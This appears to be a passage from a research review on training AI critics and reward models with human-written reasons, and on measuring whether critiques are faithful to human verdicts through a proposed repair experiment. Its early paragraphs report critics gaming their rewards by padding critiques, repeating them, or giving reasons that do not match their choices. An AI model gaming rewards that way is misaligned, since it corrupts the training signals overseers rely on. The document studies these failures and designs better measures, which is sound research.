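Rationale Consistency also tried rewarding the critic's reasons without rewarding its choice. The critic learned to give reasons that better matched the ones people stated, but it made choices that were inconsistent with its reasons, so its critiques no longer explained its choices. Multiplying the two rewards fixed this, because the critic then got no reward for good reasons unless its choice was also right.

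A milder version of the problem appeared in RM-NLHF when the bonus also applied to wrong choices. The match with human critiques stopped improving late in training and sometimes declined. Average accuracy was 62.8%, about half a point lower than with the normal rule.

The RM-NLHF researchers first measured the match by recall, and the critic began making too many points. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell, so they switched to F1, which penalizes extra arguments. After long training, the critic began repeating the same critique, and its reward for reasons rose even as its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the grading model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

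The hybrid reward has a similar weakness, because it penalizes unmatched reasons only when they come before a match. If o3 had added ten nitpicks after its three good reasons, its reward would still be 0.75. EnGRICH's formula would ignore the nitpicks too, but the critic doesn't seem to have exploited this, since Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of other critics. They caution that their rewards don't guarantee agreement with people or rule out such gaming.

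### Faithfulness or imitation

A critic could score higher on these measures by learning how annotators write. The checklists made from raters' comments leave out praise, so training on them doesn't encourage praise, which may partly explain why one-sided praise disappeared. The RM-NLHF critic also used "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than a critic trained on choices alone, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A critic can use harsher words like these whether or not its review is right.

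Style alone can't explain all of the improvement. The hybrid reward requires a specific match, and a critic has to read the ads to find that one set leaves out the product name. The critics also got better at choosing between answers to problems with a known solution. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, math and code, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 79.1% with the hybrid reward and 70.0% with training on choices alone. Direct imitation was much less effective in the tests by Li and colleagues. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce raters' critiques and choices lowered its average accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4%, although it raised Gemma's from 63.1% to 65.2%.

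These rewards probably help by teaching critics to check the work and cite what they find. That makes critiques more valid, but it doesn't show that they name the flaws that decided people's verdicts. Most of R-Align's reference reasons came from a model that had seen only people's choices, yet R-Align still produced better critics and better models. Such improvements therefore don't require human reasons, so they aren't evidence that a critic has learned them.

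Training on stated reasons can make a critic less faithful. Suppose the supervisor from the refund email example compares the cold draft with a warm one that has no spelling mistakes. She prefers the warm draft for its tone, but writes only that the other one is misspelled. A critic that picks the warm draft earns a hybrid reward of 1 if it cites the spelling and 0 if it cites the tone. With enough examples like this, the critic would learn to repeat the mistaken explanation.

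The weak result on creative writing could mean that the critic had learned the habits of HelpSteer3's raters, or only that judging stories requires different skills. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the annotators and the type of writing. Researchers could instead collect comments from new annotators on the original kinds of questions. If the improvement disappeared, the critic had probably learned the first group's habits. RM-NLHF anticipates a similar problem, since HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit populations with different regional or cultural preferences.

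A more direct test would train two critics on the same pairs. The first would be rewarded for giving the reasons raters gave, and the second for naming equally specific, valid flaws that no rater mentioned, written in the same style. Editors who didn't know which critic was which would then repair the first flaw each critic named in a new set of rejected responses, and people who had seen no critiques would judge the repaired versions. If repairs based on the first critic's critiques changed more verdicts, that critic must have learned something from the raters' reasons about which flaws matter to people. If both sets of repairs changed verdicts equally often, training on any valid flaws would have worked as well.

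## How to measure faithfulness separately from helpfulness

The usual scores for critiques mostly measure validity, overlap with a reference critique, or improvement in a revised version of the work. A critique can do well on all of these and still leave out the flaw that led people to reject the work, so these scores can't show whether training on people's reasons makes a critic more faithful.

### What existing scores measure

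*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaCritique, a score based on splitting a critique into small claims. Precision is the share of these claims that are true. Recall is the share of the claims in a reference critique that the critique also makes. GPT-4 writes the reference, splits both texts into claims and judges each claim. Its judgments matched human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as an additional human annotator's did.

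In the paper's main example, a model is told that Kevin is "far more physically versatile" than Nick and must decide which of them is injured and in bed. It wrongly answers Kevin. The critique calls the answer correct and faults only the justification, as unclear. Five of the critique's seven claims count as true, and it covers two of the reference's five, so precision is 5/7, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, half of what its formula gives.) Precision is 71% even though the critique is wrong about the most important point, because every claim counts equally.

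Recall against a long reference also penalizes people for being selective. The human critiques averaged about three claims, while GPT-4's references averaged seven. Sun and colleagues ranked four models and the human annotators, who had the highest precision (83%) but the second-lowest recall (61%). A critique that names only the flaw that led someone to reject an answer could be completely faithful to their verdict and still have low recall.

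*CRITICEVAL* (2024) uses reference critiques that GPT-4 drafted and people then corrected. GPT-4 scores each new critique from 1 to 10, treating the reference as an 8. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human experts' scores when it used the references, and 0.47 when it didn't. The references represent what experts consider a good critique, so the score measures general quality, not whether a critique gives the reasons behind anyone's verdict. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for critiques of answers about images, and its judge tended to give longer critiques higher scores even with references.

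In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model critique a solution to a problem and then write a corrected solution. The critique gets credit if the final answer is right. They adopted this method after examining an older benchmark, which gives a critique credit for correctly judging whether a solution is right or wrong. Graduate students found that 26% of the critiques they checked had the right verdict but a poor analysis.

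In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, three people mow lawns for two hours. The solution rounds down the number of lawns each person finishes and gets a total of nine. According to the critique, partly mowed lawns count toward the shared total, and the corrected answer is ten. But a model that ignored the first solution and solved the problem from scratch would also get ten. The researchers told models to write the critique first, then checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that 98% followed the instructions. That doesn't show that the corrections depended on the critiques, though.

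Raters' helpfulness scores, such as those OpenAI collected for CriticGPT, measure how useful a critique seems before anyone has used it. Rationale Consistency comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it depends on people knowing and reporting the reasons for their judgments.

### Why a better revision doesn't show faithfulness

Many researchers judge a critique by its revision gain:

Revision gain = score of the revised work − score of the original

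An editor can raise the score without using the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had Qwen3-8B revise its own answers to writing tasks and varied only the feedback. An automatic evaluator had given the original answers an average of 72.33 points.

| Feedback given to the editor | Revision gain |
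|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique of this text | 2.78 |

Revising without a critique produces about a third of the 2.78-point gain, which leaves 1.81 points that depend on the critique. Few studies of revision gain subtract this baseline, and a critic's gain means little without it. In *CriticGen* (2026), for example, 73.2% of answers improved after feedback from a trained critic, but 69.5% improved after feedback from the same model before training.

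Even after the subtraction, the gain depends on the editor's ability. Kim and colleagues replaced either the critic or the editor with a larger model. On a ten-point scale, a larger critic raised the gain by only 0.02 to 0.15 points, although a judge rated its critiques better. A larger editor working from the same critiques raised it by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

One of their examples is a story about martial arts. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the editor made most of them. The larger critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives and the ending together, but the editor carried out only isolated parts of that revision. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is. But if readers disliked the story because its parts didn't fit together, the larger critic would have been more faithful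 but less helpful.

Kim and colleagues designed a score to connect the gain to the critique. A judge model checks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the editor acts on it, and whether that aspect of the work improves. This is a better measure of helpfulness, but a critique that names only the misspelling in the refund email would pass all three checks even if nobody minded the misspelling.

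A critique can also produce a large gain by giving away the answer. In *CRITICEVAL*, models corrected 14.4% of faulty math and coding answers without feedback, 13.0% with their own critiques, and 43.7% with critiques that GPT-4 drafted and humans corrected. GPT-4 had seen the right answers when it wrote its drafts, so some of these critiques may have helped by revealing the solution.

Revision gain is more informative about validity when a task has one right answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) checked 600 critiques that had led a model to correct a wrong answer and found that 93.3% were high quality. The sample leaves out good critiques that didn't lead to a correction. In one of the paper's examples, the critic detects the error but gives poor advice, and the revised answer is still wrong.

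Researchers can learn what makes a critique helpful by damaging it in one way at a time. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) does this by making critiques of video captions inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive. To learn whether a critique is faithful to a human verdict, researchers have to change the work being critiqued instead, and hide the critique from the people judging that work.

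### A repair experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. Researchers have already tried parts of it. In studies of essay grading from the 1970s, for example, they rewrote student essays to make them stronger or weaker and compared the grades. The full experiment would have six steps:

1. **Collect verdicts.** People judge the work and write down their reasons before anyone sees a critique.
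2. **List the candidate flaws.** The list combines the flaws in people's reasons with those that several models find. Specialists merge duplicates and remove invented flaws.
3. **Repair one flaw at a time.** An editor makes a copy of the work for each flaw, fixing that flaw and leaving everything else alone. The editor also makes a control copy with only a harmless change.
4. **Collect new verdicts.** New raters each judge one copy, chosen at random. They don't know what the editor changed, and they see no critique.
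5. **Calculate each flaw's effect.** This is the drop in the share of people who reject the work.
6. **Score the critiques.** A critique gets credit for the effects of the flaws it names, up to a fixed number of flaws.

In symbols:

*e*ᵢ = *R*₀ − *R*ᵢ

Faithfulness = sum of *e*ᵢ over the flaws the critique names / sum of *e*ᵢ over all candidate flaws

Here *R*₀ is the share of raters who reject the control copy, *R*ᵢ is the share who reject the copy with flaw *i* repaired, and *e*ᵢ is the effect of that flaw.

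Each rater should see only one copy, because seeing both draws attention to whatever the editor changed, and a rater might then object to a flaw they would otherwise have overlooked. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022) describes a blind test in which evaluators compare an original and a revised text without knowing which is which. That works for finding out which text is better.

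The control copy is necessary because any edit can change a judgment. *EDIT* (2026) describes an experiment on models that grade students' answers. When a grader had given the wrong mark, the researchers rewrote one step of its reasoning and had it continue from there four separate times. For biology answers, at least one of the four attempts reached the right mark in 33.5% of cases when they rewrote the step they suspected, and in 30.0% when they rewrote a random step. Without the random-step comparison, they might have credited the whole 33.5% to finding the right step.

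### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher shows copies of the refund email to shop managers, 200 per copy, and asks whether they would send it. The email still has a cold tone, a wrong deadline and a misspelling, and it now also opens with a long sentence and doesn't explain how to return the kettle.

| Flaw repaired | Managers who reject the email | Effect of the flaw |
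|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 70% | |
| Cold tone | 40% | 30 points |
| No return instructions | 60% | 10 points |
| Misspelling | 62% | 8 points |
| Wrong deadline | 68% | 2 points |
| Long first sentence | 70% | 0 points |

The effects add up to 50 points. Repairing the deadline makes little difference because few managers check it.

Two critics then review the original email, and each may name two flaws. To measure helpfulness, an editor revises the email once with each critique and once without any. People who know the shop's rules score the three revisions out of ten, and the one made without a critique gets 4.5.

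| Critique | Faithfulness | Score after revision | Gain over revising without a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold tone, no return instructions | 40/50 = 80% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Wrong deadline, misspelling | 10/50 = 20% | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The first critique is four times as faithful as the second, but the second is almost three times as helpful. Acting on the second critique would save the customer's refund, but that critique explains poorly why managers rejected the email.

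Researchers can also use the experiment to score people's own explanations. Suppose the two reasons managers gave most often in the first step were the misspelling and the missing return instructions. Those two flaws account for 18 of the 50 points, or 36%. A critique that copied the two reasons would match the stated reasons perfectly but be less than half as faithful as the first critique. This comparison would provide a human baseline and show how far researchers can trust stated reasons as a substitute for the experiment.

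If critics could name any number of flaws, one could score 100% by naming all five, including the long sentence that nobody minded. Limiting critiques to two flaws also discourages invented ones, because each takes up a place and adds nothing to the score. But some verdicts depend on more than two flaws. If ten flaws each had the same effect, the best possible critique with two flaws would score only 20%. Researchers should therefore also report each score as a share of the best possible score, which is 80% for this email.

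The calculation covers only the flaws on the list. If nobody listed the real cause, such as the name of the trainee who wrote the email, every critique would look more faithful than it is. Researchers can check for this by showing managers a copy of the email with all the listed flaws repaired. If most managers still reject it, the list is missing something important.

### Flaws that overlap

Single repairs would miss both flaws in the letter that a reader would reject for its tone alone or its date alone. To catch them, researchers can average a flaw's effect with and without the other repair:

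Effect of flaw A = ½ × [(*R*₀ − *R*ᴀ) + (*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀʙ)]

*R*ᴀʙ is the share of people who reject the copy with both flaws repaired. If everyone rejects the letter unless the editor repairs both flaws, each flaw gets ½ × [(100 − 100) + (100 − 0)] = 50 points, so a critique that names only one gets half the credit.

Five flaws have 32 possible combinations of repairs, and ten have 1,024. Instead of testing every combination thoroughly, researchers can randomly choose which flaws to repair for each rater, so that each flaw is present for about half the raters. This also gives more precise estimates from the same number of raters. With 1,200 managers divided equally among the six copies in the worked example, each estimated effect has a margin of error of about nine points, which is larger than the effect of the misspelling. If the same managers judged random combinations, each comparison would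 have about 600 managers on each side, and the margin would be less than six points.

Random combinations are easiest when the flaws are in different sentences. Correcting a date doesn't interfere with correcting a spelling mistake elsewhere, but making the tone warmer may require rewriting the sentence that contains the date.

### Repairs that change something else

A warmer email will probably be longer, because the editor has to add an apology. If managers like it better, they may be responding to the length. People often add text when they revise. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that in the ICLR 2025 experiment with AI feedback, reviews grew by an average of 80 words when reviewers updated them and 2 words when they didn't. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers who made changes mostly elaborated on or clarified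 their points.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on length. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic check that rejects a rewritten text unless its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original's. A length limit can't catch other side effects of rewriting, such as better grammar.

*RATE* (2024) uses a cleverer solution to study reward models. In the email example, a model would rewrite the cold draft to make it warm, then rewrite the warm version to make it cold again. Researchers would compare managers' verdicts on these two rewrites, not on the original. Both have been through the rewriting model, so if it always tidies the grammar, it will have tidied both. The method works only if the second rewrite restores the coldness and leaves the other flaws in place.

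People should also check the repairs. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes the usual practice for such edits, which is to change as little as possible and have several annotators check the result. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) checked edits meant to break the reasoning in the 133 papers they used, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim. Three researchers assessed a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound, but only 79.4% changed no more than necessary. They often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged the paper, with an agreement score of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

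Dycke and Gurevych's experiment is the closest existing model for the repair experiment, although it adds flaws instead of removing them and tests reviews by models. Their control copies had only superficial changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. None of the twelve review systems reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to these changes. Yet even in a sample of papers with only superficial changes, the reviews of the original and the control copy shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system. A researcher who compared one review of a flawed paper with one of a sound paper could easily mistake this ordinary variation for a response to the flaw.

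They also tested their method on a simulated reviewer that always reported the planted flaw and lowered its score, and the method detected this. A repair experiment could include a similar test, in which the researcher adds an obvious insult to the refund email and checks whether removing it changes the verdicts. If it doesn't, the raters probably weren't reading carefully.

### Flaws that editors can't repair

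An editor can fix a deadline but can't make an unoriginal paper original or supply the results of an experiment that nobody ran. Researchers could give reviewers a copy with invented results, but they would have to warn the reviewers that some papers contain altered material and keep the copies from circulating. The warning could make reviewers more suspicious. Asking reviewers whether they would have accepted the paper with the missing experiment is easier, but it again relies on self-reports.

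For some of these flaws, researchers can reverse the test and add the flaw to a paper that lacks it. For example, they can remove an important experiment from one copy of a paper and see how many more reviewers reject that copy than the full version. This shows whether reviewers mind the flaw in general, but not whether it decided the verdict on a paper that had the flaw to begin with.

Leaving flaws that researchers couldn't repair out of the calculation would favor critics that flag spelling over critics that flag problems with ideas. Counting those flaws as having no effect would be worse. Researchers should report how many candidate flaws they couldn't repair and how often each critic flagged one of them.

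### Raters who disagree

An average effect can hide flaws that matter a great deal to individual readers. Suppose an editor removes the jokes from an article. If 30% of readers switch to accepting it because they disliked the jokes, and another 30% switch to rejecting it because they enjoyed them, the overall rejection rate stays the same. The measured effect of the jokes is therefore zero, even though they decided the verdicts of 60% of readers.

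Researchers can group raters before the experiment by their choices on other articles, then calculate faithfulness for each group. A critique that lists the jokes as a flaw would then be faithful for the raters who dislike them. If researchers formed the groups after seeing the results, chance differences between raters would look like differences in taste.

The experiment can't show what decided any one person's verdict, because it compares different people. Showing several copies to the same person would be more direct, but they might remember the work or guess what the researcher had changed. Their standards might change if there were a long gap between copies, so they would also have to judge an unchanged copy twice.

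### Cost and cheaper designs

Making the edits can be quick. GPT-4o mini took about two minutes to make each of Dycke and Gurevych's flawed papers. Collecting human verdicts is harder, especially from experts, since no conference could find 1,200 reviewers for one paper.

Researchers comparing critics can use fewer verdicts per work if they spread the raters over hundreds of papers or emails and add up the effects before calculating a critic's share. The estimate for any one work would be unreliable, but many of the random errors would cancel out in the total. The researchers would have to choose which flaws to repair before seeing any verdicts on the repaired copies, so that they couldn't pick flaws whose effects were large by chance.

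Planted flaws are a substitute that takes less work, because researchers can use an existing benchmark of original and altered papers instead of compiling a list of candidate flaws. Once different reviewers have judged the two versions, researchers can check whether critics give more prominence to flaws that change more verdicts. The weakness is that people may react differently to a flaw in otherwise good work than to the same flaw in work with many problems.

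Regression takes even less effort if people have already judged the work and marked its flaws, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The regression predicts the judgments from the marked flaws, and a critique gets credit for each type of flaw it names in proportion to that type's weight. Features inferred from people's choices can replace the marked flaws, so no one has to list the types of flaw in advance.

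| Design | What changes in the work | What it shows about the human verdict | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with stated reasons | Nothing | What people believe influenced them | People misreport their reasons | Low if comments exist |
| Revision gain | Anything the editor chooses | Little, unless people like the original raters judge the result | It depends on the editor | Low with a model as judge |
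| Regression on flaw lists | Nothing | The average association of each type of flaw with verdicts | Flaws often occur together | Moderate |
| Planted flaws with human verdicts | One added flaw | The effect of that flaw | It may not resemble a natural flaw | Moderate |
| Repair experiment | One or more flaws removed | The effects of the flaws in the original work | Repairs have side effects, and some flaws can't be repaired | High |

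Editing the critique and having the critic score the work again tests the critique's faithfulness to the critic's own verdict, so it doesn't belong in this table.

Researchers could also shorten the repair experiment by using a regression to choose which flaws to repair first. If the regression shows that managers reject misspelled emails much more often than others, researchers could correct the spelling in a few dozen rejected emails and have new managers judge them. If most managers still rejected the emails, the researchers could repair the tone next.
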